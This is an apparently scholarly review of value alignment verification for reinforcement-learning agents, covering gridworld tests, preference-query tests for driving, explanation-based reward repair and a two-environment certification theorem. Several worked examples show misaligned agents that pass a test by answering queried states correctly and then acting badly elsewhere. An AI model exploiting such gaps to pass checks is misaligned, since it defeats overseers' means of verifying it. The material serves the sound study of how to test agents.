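In the delivery garden, only two half-spaces matter. The robot's reward for the depot must be positive, and its penalty for the flowerbed must be at least 0.09 times as large as that reward. A demonstration that starts at the gate and follows the path reveals both half-spaces, so the algorithm needs no other demonstration. The test consists of three questions, about the gate and the two path cells. The first step already reveals both half-spaces, so the other two questions seem unnecessary.

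### States from the aligned reward polytope

The third heuristic drops those extra steps. The tester computes the rows of Δ, removes the redundant ones by linear programming, and notes which state each remaining row came from. The tester then asks the agent for its action in only those states. Brown and colleagues call this test ARP-bb, for "aligned reward polytope, black box".

In the garden, the row about the flowerbed comes from the gate. The row about the depot comes from the gate and both path cells, because a robot that likes the depot shouldn't wait in any of those places. These three copies point in the same direction, so the tester keeps only one. The test has one question if the tester keeps the copy from the gate, since the flowerbed row comes from there too, and two if the tester keeps the copy from the second path cell.

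The choice of which copy the tester keeps affects an action test but not an exact test. The table shows the share of misaligned robots that would pass each test, assuming that the robots are rational, their two weights point in a uniformly random direction, and they choose at random between equally good actions. Under these assumptions, about 24% of all robots are aligned.

| Test | Cells queried | Misaligned robots that pass |
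|---|---|---|
| Critical states, t = 1 | flowerbed | 34.6% |
| Critical states, t = 0.5 | flowerbed, gate | 15.3% |
| Critical states, t = 0.2 | all four | none |
| Teaching | gate, both path cells | none |
| Polytope, copy from the gate | gate | 16.4% |
| Polytope, copy from the second path cell | gate, second path cell | none |

The robots that pass the gate question have rewards that penalize both the flowerbed and the depot. Such a robot gets the same reward for waiting at the gate as for waiting along the path, so half the time it sets off along the path, as the tester wants, and then stops for good before the depot. A question about the second path cell exposes it, because the next move from there would take it to the depot.

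These percentages depend on which robots take the test. Suppose every candidate dislikes flowerbeds and likes the depot, as we might expect if someone has tried to train them for this job. Then the only misaligned candidates are those that cut across the flowerbed. The share of misaligned candidates that pass rises from 34.6% to 100% for the flowerbed question and falls from 16.4% to zero for the gate question.

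### Why a correct action does not establish the half-space

Take a row of Δ that comes from state s, where a is the tester's action and b is an alternative. The exact test requires

w′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0,

where the feature counts μ assume that the agent follows the tester's policy after its first action. But when a rational agent chooses a, its choice only shows that

w′·(μ′(s, a) − μ′(s, b)) ≥ 0,

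where μ′ assumes that the agent carries on as the agent itself would. An agent may therefore take the right action because it plans to do something wrong afterwards.

The depot-averse robot was an example, but it needed a tie to get through. A misaligned agent can also pass without one. Suppose a robot collects one of three prizes, after which the task ends. The tester values red at 10, blue at 8 and green at 4, γ is 0.9, and no other cell carries a reward. The robot has a choice in three places:

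- In the hall, it can take the blue prize or go on to the gallery. The gallery is better for the tester, at 8.1 against 7.2.
- In the gallery, it can take the red prize, worth 9 from there, or the green one, worth 3.6.
- In the yard, it can take the blue prize, worth 7.2, or enter a shed where chance decides between red and green with equal odds, which is worth 5.67.

With the features in the order red, green, blue, the hall gives the row (0.81, 0, −0.9) and the yard gives (−0.405, −0.405, 0.9). These rows add up to (0.405, −0.405, 0), which is 0.45 times the gallery's row. Linear programming therefore removes the gallery's row, and the polytope test covers only the hall and the yard.

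Suppose a robot values red at 4 and green at 10 but agrees with the tester about blue. In the hall it heads for the gallery to get the green prize. In the yard it takes the blue prize, because the shed is also worth only 5.67 to it. It passes the test, then takes green in the gallery, where the tester loses 5.4. The exact tests would have caught this robot, because its weights score −3.96 on the hall's row and, if asked, it would choose the blue prize at once over the red prize by way of the gallery.

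The teaching test catches this robot too, because the demonstration that starts in the hall continues through the gallery. A critical-state test with t = 1, which covers only the gallery, also catches it. But the critical-state test would pass a robot that values blue at 9.5 and otherwise agrees with the tester. That robot takes the blue prize in the hall, which leaves the tester 0.9 worse off.

The extra steps in a demonstration can do more than catch an occasional bad agent. Suppose that moves have certain results, and that a rational agent answers correctly in s and in every state that the tester's policy visits afterwards. The agent then does exactly what the tester would do from s onwards, so the value it gets from action a is w′·μ(s, a). Its best value after action b is at least w′·μ(s, b), because following the tester's policy after b is one of its options. As the agent preferred a,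 it follows that

w′·μ(s, a) ≥ w′·μ(s, b).

The answers along the whole route therefore show that the agent's reward weights lie in the half-space or on its boundary. If the demonstrations cover every non-redundant half-space and run until the task ends, any rational agent that has the same features and passes the test must have a reward in the consistent reward set. Such an agent can be misaligned only if its weights lie exactly on the boundary or if ties in the tester's own reward cause the problem described earlier.

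A tester can repair the polytope test in the same way, by adding every state that the tester's policy would visit after each queried state. In the prize example, this adds one question, about the gallery. On a large grid it can add many more, which removes most of the saving over the teaching test. The teaching test loses its advantage if the demonstrations stop early. If each demonstration showed only one action, the test for the prize example would again cover only the hall and the yard. If moves have uncertain results, one demonstration shows only one of the routes the agent might end up taking.

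An agent with a boundary reward can also still pass a short test by chance. For example, if an agent's reward is zero everywhere and it chooses uniformly among four actions, it passes a two-state test with probability (1/4)² = 1/16 when each state has one optimal action, and (2/4)² = 1/4 when each state has two.

Repeating the questions makes the agent less likely to pass by luck, but only if it makes a new choice each time. The tester could instead ask for every action the agent considers optimal, and the agent with no preferences would have to name all four.

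### What the tests cost to compute

All three tests start from the tester's optimal action values. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions and three features, the critical-state test then only requires computing 100 averages.

The polytope test also needs the feature counts of every action in every cell, 1,200 numbers in total, and it produces up to 300 rows. The tester may have to solve one linear program for each row, with three unknowns and up to 299 constraints. The teaching test needs all of this and the candidate demonstrations. With one 20-step demonstration from each cell, the tester compares 2,000 actions with three alternatives each before choosing greedily among the demonstrations.

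These computations are quick on a grid, and the tester does them only once per environment, but every new agent has to answer the questions. If each question requires placing a physical robot in a particular spot, a shorter test can easily be worth a few minutes of computing.

In environments too large to list every state, a critical-state test may become preferable to the polytope and teaching tests. Those two compare feature counts across all states and require a reward that is linear in known features. A critical-state test needs only an estimate of Q⋆, which a neural network can provide even when the reward is non-linear. The tester can score whatever states are available, such as those in a driving log. But if the estimate is wrong about which actions greatly reduce return, the tester may leave out critical states, and the limit of |A|t/(1 − γ) no longer holds.

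### The gridworld comparison

Brown and colleagues compared the heuristics with the exact tests on random gridworlds. They generated 50 environments for each setting and sampled 50 reward functions for the agents being tested.

The exact tests caught every misaligned agent. It is less clear which heuristic is more accurate, the teaching test or the polytope test, because the paper's discussion of the results is contradictory. The argument about complete routes favours the teaching test in grids like these, where every move has one possible result, provided the demonstrations are long enough. It doesn't show how large the difference would be for a typical random agent.

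Because the plotted accuracy counts only false positives, a test that failed every agent would get a perfect score. Leaving out false negatives favours the exact tests. When the tester has ties, a weight or preference test can fail aligned agents, while an action test that accepts every optimal action never does. Counting both kinds of error could therefore narrow the gap between the exact tests and the heuristics.

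Sampling the agents' rewards at random also affects the result. As in the delivery garden, a random reward often differs from the tester's in some major way that many questions would reveal. A carefully trained agent is more likely to go wrong in only a few states, and the experiment gives little indication of how the heuristics would rank on such agents.

Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because there are only 50 environments. Testing 50 agents in each gives up to 2,500 verdicts per setting, but all agents in the same environment take the same test. If the test works in all 50 environments, it could still fail in up to about 6% of environments, at 95% confidence.

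### An independent reproduction

In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) repeated the gridworld work for ReScience C, a replication journal. They wrote the whole pipeline from scratch in Python, with some help from the original code and from emails with the original authors. The project took about two months. In the first, they aimed to reproduce the results for the exact tests and the heuristics. In the second, they varied the experiments, using rewards non-linear in the features and a larger set of actions.

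Their abstract reports high accuracy with low false positive and false negative rates, but gives no figures. It is useful that they considered false negatives, which the original plots leave out. If an aligned agent is one that behaves optimally in every state, the three action tests should have no false negatives. Any that occur would have to come from the handling of ties, numerical error or a different definition of alignment.

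How much trouble non-linear rewards cause depends on the features. If each cell has exactly one colour, any rule that assigns a reward to each colour is already linear, with one weight per colour. Squaring or otherwise transforming the weights just produces new weights, so the theory still applies. Problems arise when features interact. Suppose a cell can be wet, steep or both, and the agent dislikes a wet slope far more than the sum of its dislikes for water and slopes. No pair of weights describes that agent, so the inequalities in Δ can lead to the wrong verdict. A tester who knows about the interaction can restore linearity by adding "wet and steep" as a third feature.

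Increasing the number of actions from four to eight cuts a random guesser's chance of passing a two-state test from 1/16 to 1/64, if each state still has one optimal action. It also raises the maximum number of rows on a grid of 100 cells from 300 to 700, which gives the linear programs more rows to remove. The number of critical states can rise or fall, because the added actions may be better or worse than the average of the old ones.

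Panigrahi and Patnaik found the algorithms easy to implement but struggled to understand why the heuristics work. Because their implementation succeeded, the original results are less likely to have come from a programming error. But a second set of gridworld experiments can't provide the missing proof that an agent that acts correctly in the chosen states will also act correctly elsewhere.

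## How can a test be built when the human cannot write the reward down?

Even specialists find it hard to write down a reward function. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* describes work from 2022 that found major flaws in hand-designed reward functions for autonomous driving and proposed eight sanity checks for them. Watching two short drives and picking the better one is much easier. When the tester's values are implicit, Brown and colleagues build the test from choices like these.

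The exact tests compare optimal actions with suboptimal ones in every state. A tester who has no reward function can't do this, and a car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds. Instead, the tester answers the same kind of preference query that an agent would. Each answer gives a half-space of reward weights, and the overlap of these half-spaces stands in for the aligned reward polytope. The tester, or a program acting for them, builds the test in four steps:

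1. Ask the tester to choose between pairs of trajectories, and work out which reward weights are probable given the answers.
2. Remove duplicate questions.
3. Remove questions where the estimated difference in value between the two trajectories is below the tolerance ε.
4. Remove redundant questions by linear programming.

The agent passes if it gives the same answer as the tester to every remaining question. The agent only has to compare trajectories, so its values can be implicit too.

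### Learning the tester's values from choices

For the first step, Brown and colleagues use a method that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, developed for robots that learn from people. It assumes that people usually pick the better trajectory but make more mistakes when the two are close. If trajectory A has features Φ(A) and value R(A) = w·Φ(A), the probability of choosing A over B is

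e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

A person chooses correctly about 95% of the time when the values differ by 3, but 52% of the time when they differ by 0.1. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate weight vector by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer. Rescaling the results gives the posterior distribution over the weights.

The program also has to choose the next question. An earlier method, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out the most weights. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that can move at any speed up to 10 metres per second. To split that range in half, a program using volume removal would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could answer. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that showing the same trajectory twice maximises the volume-removal objective, although the answer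 would reveal nothing.

Their own method maximises the expected information from the answer q to a question Q:

H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the program is about the answer. The second is how unsure a person with known weights would be, averaged over the weights. Suppose the program thinks a passenger is equally likely to be cautious or in a hurry. If it shows the same drive twice, both terms are 1 bit and the question is worth nothing. If cautious passengers choose the first of two drives 95% of the time and hurried ones choose the second 95% of the time, the second term falls to 0.29 and the question is worth 0.71 bits. Volume removal scores these two questions equally.

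In a user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, and found the information-based questions easier. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. To make the answers more consistent, the researchers first asked participants to rank plain-language descriptions of the features.

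Brown and colleagues use the forced-choice version of the method. Bıyık and colleagues also tried an "about equal" option, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation. Without that option, a tester who has no preference must make an arbitrary choice. That choice still creates a half-space, and an agent might later fail the test for disagreeing with it.

### Turning the answers into a test

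The program sometimes repeats a question because it treats the answers as noisy. Repetition helps it learn the weights but adds nothing to the test, so the second step removes the duplicates.

For the third step, it averages the weights in the posterior distribution to get a single estimate ŵ. It then keeps a question only if the tester's preferred trajectory is better than the other by at least ε under that estimate:

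ŵ·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ ε.

In an invented example, a car's trajectories have three features: how well it keeps to its lane, how fast it makes progress, and how close it comes to another car. The estimated weights are (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). The tester has answered six questions. Each difference in the table is the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the rejected one.

| Question | Difference in features | Estimated gap | Test with ε = 0.5 | Test with ε = 1 |
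|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | 1.3 | keep | keep |
| 2 | (1, 0, −1) | 1.3 | duplicate | duplicate |
| 3 | (2, −1, 0) | 0.7 | keep | gap too small |
| 4 | (3, −1, −1) | 2.0 | redundant | keep |
| 5 | (0.2, −0.5, −0.3) | 0.19 | gap too small | gap too small |
| 6 | (−0.4, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.21 | gap too small | gap too small |

With a tolerance of 0.5, questions 1 and 3 remain. Question 4 is redundant because its difference is the sum of theirs. With a tolerance of 1, the program removes question 3, so question 4 is no longer redundant and has to stay. The program removes redundant questions last because removing question 4 first and then applying a tolerance of 1 would leave only question 1.

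An agent with weights (0.4, 1, −0.8) values speed more than the tester does. It fails the first test because it scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on question 3. It passes the second with scores of 1.2 and 1.0.

Question 6 has a negative gap, which means the tester's answer conflicts with the weights estimated from all the answers together and may have been a mistake. The filter removes such questions at any tolerance, so it also removes some of the tester's mistakes. If even one wrong answer stayed in the test, an agent that shared the tester's values exactly would fail.

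Brown and colleagues describe a more cautious filter, which removes a question if the probability that its gap exceeds ε is below δ. They state that each remaining question has a gap of at least ε with probability 1 − δ, but the rule as written guarantees only a probability of δ. With δ = 0.05, it would keep a question that had a 6% chance of a large enough gap. To provide the stated guarantee, the program should remove every question whose probability is below 1 − δ. In their experiments, the cautious filter and the simpler one gave similar results.

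### What the filter guarantees

The filter is meant to remove questions that an ε-value aligned agent might answer wrongly. The next two arguments, which are original, show that the filter only partly succeeds.

Suppose an agent can follow one of three trajectories, which the tester values at 10, 9.5 and 0. The agent values them at 1, 3 and 2. It follows the second, so the tester loses 0.5, which is within a tolerance of 1. But if the tester asks it to compare the first with the third, it prefers the third. The tester's values for these two differ by 10, so the filter keeps the question and the agent fails.

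The filter does better at stopping misaligned agents. Suppose each action has only one possible result, and the tester asks about every pair of trajectories from a given start whose true gap is at least ε. A rational agent that passes must lose less than ε from that start. If it lost ε or more, it would be following a trajectory at least ε worse than the tester's best. Because it is rational, it would rank that trajectory at least as high as the best one, and so fail the question about that pair. However, a real test contains only a few of these pairs, and the tester has to estimate the gaps.

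### Why comparing two poor trajectories makes a test too strict

Elicitation questions share a weakness of random preference queries. The program often shows the tester two trajectories that are both far from ideal. An aligned agent may rank them differently from the tester, and these pairs can end up in the test.

Suppose the tester ranks five trajectories from the same start, and an agent's values for them are independent draws from one continuous distribution. One in five such agents shares the tester's favourite and is therefore aligned from that start, but only one in 120 ranks all five in the tester's order. A test that included all ten pairs would fail 23 of every 24 aligned agents, whereas a test with only the four pairs that include the tester's favourite would pass all the aligned agents and no others.

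Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general reason to think elicitation questions make good test questions. They still expect them to be useful, because elicitation also cuts the space of weights into half-spaces, using questions chosen to be informative. But elicitation is meant to locate the tester's own weights, whereas a test has to find the edge of the region where behaviour remains acceptable. If elicitation succeeds, its later questions separate the tester from agents with only slightly different weights, many of which may drive just as well. The filter on ε can remove some of those questions, since a cut close to the estimated weights often means a small gap.

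Random questions made Brown and colleagues' tests too strict, so for future work they suggest generating trajectories that are optimal under the estimated reward and comparing them with random worse ones.

### The simulated driving experiment

Brown and colleagues tried the pipeline in a simulator where a car shares the road with another vehicle. In the version Bıyık and colleagues describe, the reward has four features: how close the car is to the centre of a lane, how far its speed is from a target, how well it lines up with the road, and how close it is to the other vehicle.

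A program with a hidden reward function answered questions in place of the human. The researchers ran ten replications, each with new hidden weights and at least 1,000 questions. They built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of the answers, with tolerances from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1. To score each test, they generated 100,000 candidate reward functions scattered around the hidden one and adjusted the spread so that, where possible, 45% to 55% of the candidates counted as aligned.

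Accuracy rose with the number of answers but improved little beyond 50. The best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them needed only six of its original 100 questions. A passenger could answer 50 questions about short drives in one sitting, and a six-question test is short enough to give to any number of cars.

The researchers counted a candidate as aligned if, among the 1,000 or more questions elicited in that replication, it agreed with the hidden reward on every one with a large enough gap. They did not compute how each candidate would drive or how much value it would lose. The accuracy therefore shows how well a short test predicts the result of a much longer test of the same kind.

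A candidate that would drive perfectly could count as misaligned because it ranked two bad drives differently than the human did. If the short test also failed that candidate, the experiment counted the result as a success. A candidate could also agree with the human on every elicited question and still drive badly in a situation that none of the questions covered.

The labelling also makes a short test unlikely to fail a candidate labelled as aligned, because the short and long tests draw their questions from the same pool. A candidate that agrees with the hidden reward on the whole pool would pass any test drawn from it, unless the tester answered a question wrongly or the filter kept a question that the labelling left out. The experiment therefore can't show how often a short test would fail agents that drive well.

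The perfect scores are also the best results from 2,040 tests, which covered 51 tolerances, four numbers of answers and ten replications. Some combinations could be easy. If the tolerance is so high that no question has a large enough gap, every candidate counts as aligned, so a test with no questions passes them all and is always right. Balancing the classes was supposed to prevent this, but when the researchers could not balance them, they used the last reasonable set of candidates.

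### A pilot with real preferences

Brown and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which they answered the questions themselves. The best test was 72% accurate. Guessing would have been about 50% accurate, because they had chosen the candidates so that roughly half would be aligned.

Because this experiment had no hidden reward to compare against, the researchers generated an optimal trajectory for each candidate, watched it, and labelled the candidate as aligned if the driving looked reasonable. This is closer to what a passenger cares about than agreement on 1,000 questions. But the researchers call the procedure unjustified, because it doesn't examine states that a reasonable driver would rarely reach. For example, one normal drive wouldn't reveal that a car reacts badly after a skid.

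As the tolerance rose from zero, the filter removed noisy questions, and fewer aligned candidates failed. Most aligned candidates passed once the tolerance reached about 1. Above that, each further question removed added more misaligned candidates than aligned ones to those that passed. The 72% is the peak of this curve, so the same tolerance would probably score somewhat lower on a new set of candidates.

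The human testers in the pilot judged what they saw on the screen, while the test reduced each drive to a few features. The simulation could not test the effect of this difference. Brown and colleagues take the pilot's result as a hint that the method can work even if the features don't capture a person's preferences perfectly. But they designed the test and also supplied and judged the answers, so the pilot is weak evidence of how other people would do. They leave a full user study to future work.

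### Asking an agent to explain its reward

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents REVEALE, a framework for testing an agent that has learned a reward function from ranked trajectories. The tester names a state and asks the agent to explain the reward it assigns there. If the tester rejects the explanation, their feedback changes the agent's reward function.

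One example is a self-driving car that has learned from human drivers who always stopped for pedestrians walking dogs. The data contain no dogs without a person. The car might have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. All four rules fit the data, but the designers want only the third.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024) gives an example in which a car explains its reward with numbers. Asked about a pedestrian with dogs, the car reports a reward of −0.1 and attributes it to four features: 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the two together and 0.1 to other objects. The low figure for dogs suggests that the car might not stop for a dog by itself. The tester learns this from a familiar state, without having to think of the case where a dog is alone.

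One objection to the tests of Brown and colleagues is that they can detect a misaligned reward but can't correct it. Another is that they can check an agent only in situations that occur during training. A workshop paper, *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (2023), adds that such methods aren't interpretable and may need extra knowledge, such as the agent's value function.

The first objection is right, although a buyer who wants to accept or reject a finished product may not need to repair it. The second goes too far, because exact alignment covers every state of the environment the tester describes, whether or not the agent trained there, and a preference query can compare trajectories that contain a lone dog. The real difficulty is thinking to include the dog. As for extra knowledge, preference tests don't need the agent's value function, but REVEALE needs access to the agent's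 reward function to generate the explanations, so a tester who can only observe a car's choices couldn't use it.

### How the repair works

REVEALE begins by estimating a posterior distribution over reward functions from the ranked trajectories, using the same kind of choice model as Bıyık and colleagues. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the most probable reward function and explain its output in each test state.
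2. Ask the tester to approve or reject each explanation.
3. For each rejected explanation, ask the tester for the correct one, or show an explanation from another probable reward function and ask which of the two is closer to the correct reasoning.
4. Update the posterior distribution with this feedback.

It stops when the tester approves the explanations in all the test states.

Mahmud and colleagues use three existing methods to generate explanations. The first is the gradient of the reward, which shows how much the reward would change with a small increase in each feature. The second is a saliency map, which is the absolute value of that gradient. The third is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the reward function's outputs near a given state.

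With a linear reward, the gradient is the weight vector w in every state, so a single correct gradient explanation from the tester identifies the intended reward. This is their most favourable theoretical result, but giving that explanation amounts to writing the reward down, which the tester can't do here. If the method compares explanations by the angle between them, as in their analysis, the explanation fixes only the direction of the weights, but behaviour depends only on that direction.

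A saliency map leaves more uncertainty because it doesn't show the signs of the features' weights. With d features, up to 2ᵈ combinations of signs fit the map, or 32 for five features. A car's reward could match the map whether it penalizes or rewards getting close to dogs.

Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. For this case, they calculate that

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

random comparisons are enough to remove x% of the possible rewards on average. Removing 99% would take seven comparisons. This relies on the same halving assumption as the claim about random preference queries, and it is too optimistic for the same reason. Mahmud and colleagues themselves caution that real explanations may not behave like random vectors.

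They also assume that the feedback contains no mistakes. For linear rewards, the method gives zero probability to any reward that contradicts an answer, so a single wrong answer permanently rules out the intended reward. A tester who gets 2% of comparisons wrong has about a 73% chance of making at least one mistake in 64 comparisons. The version for neural networks tolerates mistakes better because it penalises rewards that disagree with the feedback instead of ruling them out. The 2024 paper leaves formal guarantees for imperfect critics to future work.

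### Results in five domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains where the training data left out something important or contained features that always occurred together. In one grid, for example, lava never appeared during training. In a route-planning task, roads with good mobile coverage also tended to have many accidents.

The baseline learned only from ranked trajectories, 128 for each of the three domains with linear rewards and 1,024 for each of the two with non-linear rewards. REVEALE also received 64 or 256 comparisons between explanations. The table gives the average reward each learned policy earned in new test environments, over 60 random seeds.

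| Domain | Baseline | Gradient | Saliency map | LIME | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Planning a route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

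Gradient explanations came close to the best possible result in every domain except route planning, where they closed about two thirds of the gap. Their worst result there was −4.7, compared with −24.0 for the baseline. Collecting more trajectories would not have helped as much. The baseline's accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories with linear rewards and 1,024 with non-linear ones, because further trajectories from the same source contained no information about the new situations.

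In the domain with dogs, the saliency method earned −15.6, far worse than the −4.19 the baseline earned without any feedback on explanations, so a misleading explanation can do more harm than none. Mahmud and colleagues conclude from their results on ranking trajectories that any of the three kinds of explanation improves on the baseline, but the rewards don't support this for saliency maps.

They also report that policies learned from gradient or LIME rankings ran into people or dogs in 11% of cases, and that the penalty for this is large. But these policies earned only 0.01 less than the best possible average. Spread over 11% of cases, that is a penalty of only about 0.09 per encounter. These figures are consistent only if the best policy also had such encounters.

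The experiments show that feedback on explanations can fix errors that more data of the same kind would leave in place, but not that explanations are better than other questions. REVEALE received information that the baseline never had. A fair baseline would have used the same 64 comparisons on trajectories that included lava or a lone dog.

### What the critic must already know

The 2024 paper calls the tester a critic, who may be a person or an automated function. It assumes that the critic can reason about rewards, for example by picking out a feature that makes a state good or bad. The critic doesn't have to foresee every new situation, but they do need some relevant knowledge. They can reject the car's explanation only if they know that dogs deserve their own weight and notice that 0.15 is too low, and they can reject a map that ignores lava only if they know that lava is dangerous.

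The critic therefore needs to know which features matter, in which direction and roughly how much. This takes less knowledge than writing a complete reward function but more than answering a preference query, since a passenger can prefer one drive to another without knowing why. *Tell me why*, a 2024 paper on training agents with human preferences and explanations, describes the method as limited to cases where people can understand the features.

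Comparing explanations can also mislead the test, because the reward closer to the tester's own can produce worse behaviour. Comparing behaviour avoids this problem. In an original example, the tester of the delivery robot from earlier sections has weights of −2 for the flowerbed and 10 for the depot. A reward with weights (−0.8, 10) points about 7 degrees away from the tester's weights, and one with weights (−4, 10) points about 10 degrees away, so a perfectly accurate critic would prefer the first explanation. But a robot with the first reward cuts across the flowerbed, which leaves the tester 0.99 worse off, while a robot with the second always takes the path. The feedback would rule out the aligned reward and keep the misaligned one. More comparisons would eventually correct this, but a critic who judges explanations by similarity can't tell how many are enough.

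Mahmud and colleagues describe explanation-based assessment as simple and effective for non-experts, but neither the 2023 conference paper nor the 2024 paper reports human participants, so there is no direct evidence for this. Participants in the study by Bıyık and colleagues found it easy to compare well-chosen trajectories, but they were teaching a robot, not testing one, and they never had to judge a list of feature weights. The 2024 paper proposes explanations in ordinary language as a next step. The critic might find these easier to judge, but would also need some assurance that they accurately described the agent's reward.

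### Testing again after a repair

REVEALE repeats its questions until the agent passes, so an eventual pass is weaker evidence of alignment than a pass on the first attempt. The agent may have learned the intended reward, or another reward that also produces acceptable explanations in the tested states. If the reward is non-linear, an explanation in one state may provide little information about the reward in another.

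Mahmud and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by evaluating the repaired agent in new environments, where they know the true reward. A tester who can't write the reward down can't do this, but could set aside some states before the repair begins and ask about them only at the end, or finish with preference questions not used in training. If the agent fails and the tester uses the answers for another repair, the next test will need new questions.

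## Can one test certify an agent across many environments?

An agent that passes an exact test in one environment may still behave badly in another. Suppose a robot has weights of (1, 0.05, 0.08) for goal, white and water. In the white-cell environment, it scores 0.045 and 0.018 on the two rows of the test, so it passes and goes straight to the goal. But when two equally long routes lead to the goal, one across a white cell and one across a water cell, it takes the water route. With the tester's weights of (50, −1, −50) and a discount factor of 0.9, that route scores 0.9 × 49 = 44.1 points less than the white one. The white-cell test did not reveal this problem because water there only causes a delay.

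Theorem 2 in Brown and colleagues' paper states that two test environments are enough to certify an agent in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions, transitions, starting states and discount factor change. The theorem assumes that the tester can build the two environments freely, but it doesn't require the tester's reward to be linear in known features. The worked numbers, criticisms and repairs in this section are original unless a source is named.

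### Similar rewards lead to similar behaviour

The theorem depends on Lemma 2. If the tester's reward R and the agent's reward R′ differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, then a rational agent with reward R′ loses at most ε under R, starting from any state of any environment with discount factor γ.

1. Take any policy and any starting state. The two rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 at each step, and the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). The policy's values under the two rewards therefore differ by at most ε/2.
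2. Let π⋆ be the tester's best policy. By step 1, it is worth at least V⋆(s) − ε/2 under the agent's reward.
3. The agent is rational, so its own policy π is worth at least as much as π⋆ under its own reward.
4. By step 1 again, going back to the tester's reward lowers the value of π by at most ε/2. So Vπ(s) ≥ V⋆(s) − ε.

The lemma holds in every environment because its proof doesn't use the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the rewards may differ by up to 0.05 in each state. The bound is slightly loose because the agent can't change the reward of the state it starts in, so the most it can lose is γε, or 0.9.

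The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Other work uses distances between rewards that account for this. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) bounds the loss by a distance between standardised rewards. The distances in *STARC* (2023) bound the worst-case loss from both below and above, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for that loss to be small. However, a tester needs to know both reward functions to compute such a distance.

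To remove differences of scale, Brown and colleagues use a normal form from Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

[R](s) = (R(s) − min R) / (max R − min R).

A reward's normal form is shifted and scaled so that the best state has a reward of 1 and the worst has 0. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when their normal forms are the same. The tester has to rescale ε too. For the weights (50, −1, −50), the range is 100, so a tolerance of 10 points becomes ε = 0.1.

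### Two environments made of gambles

In both test environments, the tester's best and worst states trap the agent forever. In every other state, the agent can stay where it is or gamble. The gamble takes it to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. The two environments differ only in these odds:

- at low odds, α = [R](s) − ε(1 − γ)/2, or 0 if that is negative;
- at high odds, α = [R](s) + ε(1 − γ)/2, or 1 if that is more than 1.

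The agent passes if it always stays at low odds and always gambles at high odds.

Suppose three states have normalised rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. In the middle state, the gamble succeeds 35% of the time in the first environment and 45% in the second. Staying there forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 to the tester. Gambling is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.35 × 10 = 3.55 in the first environment and 4.45 in the second. More generally, a rational agent stays if its reward for the middle state is higher than the average reward of the gamble's outcomes, and this comparison doesn't depend on γ as long as γ is above zero.

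| Agent's rewards for the tester's best, middle and worst states | At 35% odds | At 45% odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4, 0) | stays | gambles | pass |
| (30, 18, 10) | stays | gambles | pass |
| (1, 0.44, 0) | stays | gambles | pass |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | stays | stays | fail |
| (1, 0.3, 0) | gambles | gambles | fail |
| (0, 0.6, 1) | gambles | stays | fail |
| (5, 5, 5) | either | either | may pass |

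The published proof works through three cases, but a shorter argument is enough. Let M and m be the agent's rewards in the tester's best and worst states, and let x be its reward in some other state. If the agent passes, then

α_low M + (1 − α_low) m ≤ x ≤ α_high M + (1 − α_high) m.

The right side minus the left side is (α_high − α_low)(M − m). This can't be negative, and α_high is greater than α_low, so M is at least m. If M is greater than m, we can rescale the agent's rewards so that M = 1 and m = 0. Then x lies between the two odds, within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the tester's reward, and Lemma 2 limits the loss to ε. If M equals m, every x also equals m, so the agent's reward is constant and the argument fails.

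Brown and colleagues say the test "determines" ε-value alignment, but some agents within the tolerance fail it. The agent with rewards (1, 0.5, 0) overvalues the middle state by 0.1. With γ = 0.9, its worst mistake is to stay there forever when it should have left, a loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. It is therefore aligned in every environment for a tester who tolerates a loss of 1, but it fails the test.

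### What "two queries" counts

Each of the two queries requires a complete policy from the agent. With 100 states, the agent has to choose an action in 98 of them in each environment, for a total of 196 answers. The number of answers grows with the number of states, even though the number of environments stays at two.

The agent also has to know the odds and plan for each new environment, so the test doesn't work on a fixed policy trained for one garden. The two gambles have to be offered in separate environments. If both were available in the same one, an agent that wants to reach the best state would always prefer the high-odds gamble to the low-odds one, and the tester would never learn whether it preferred staying to the low-odds gamble.

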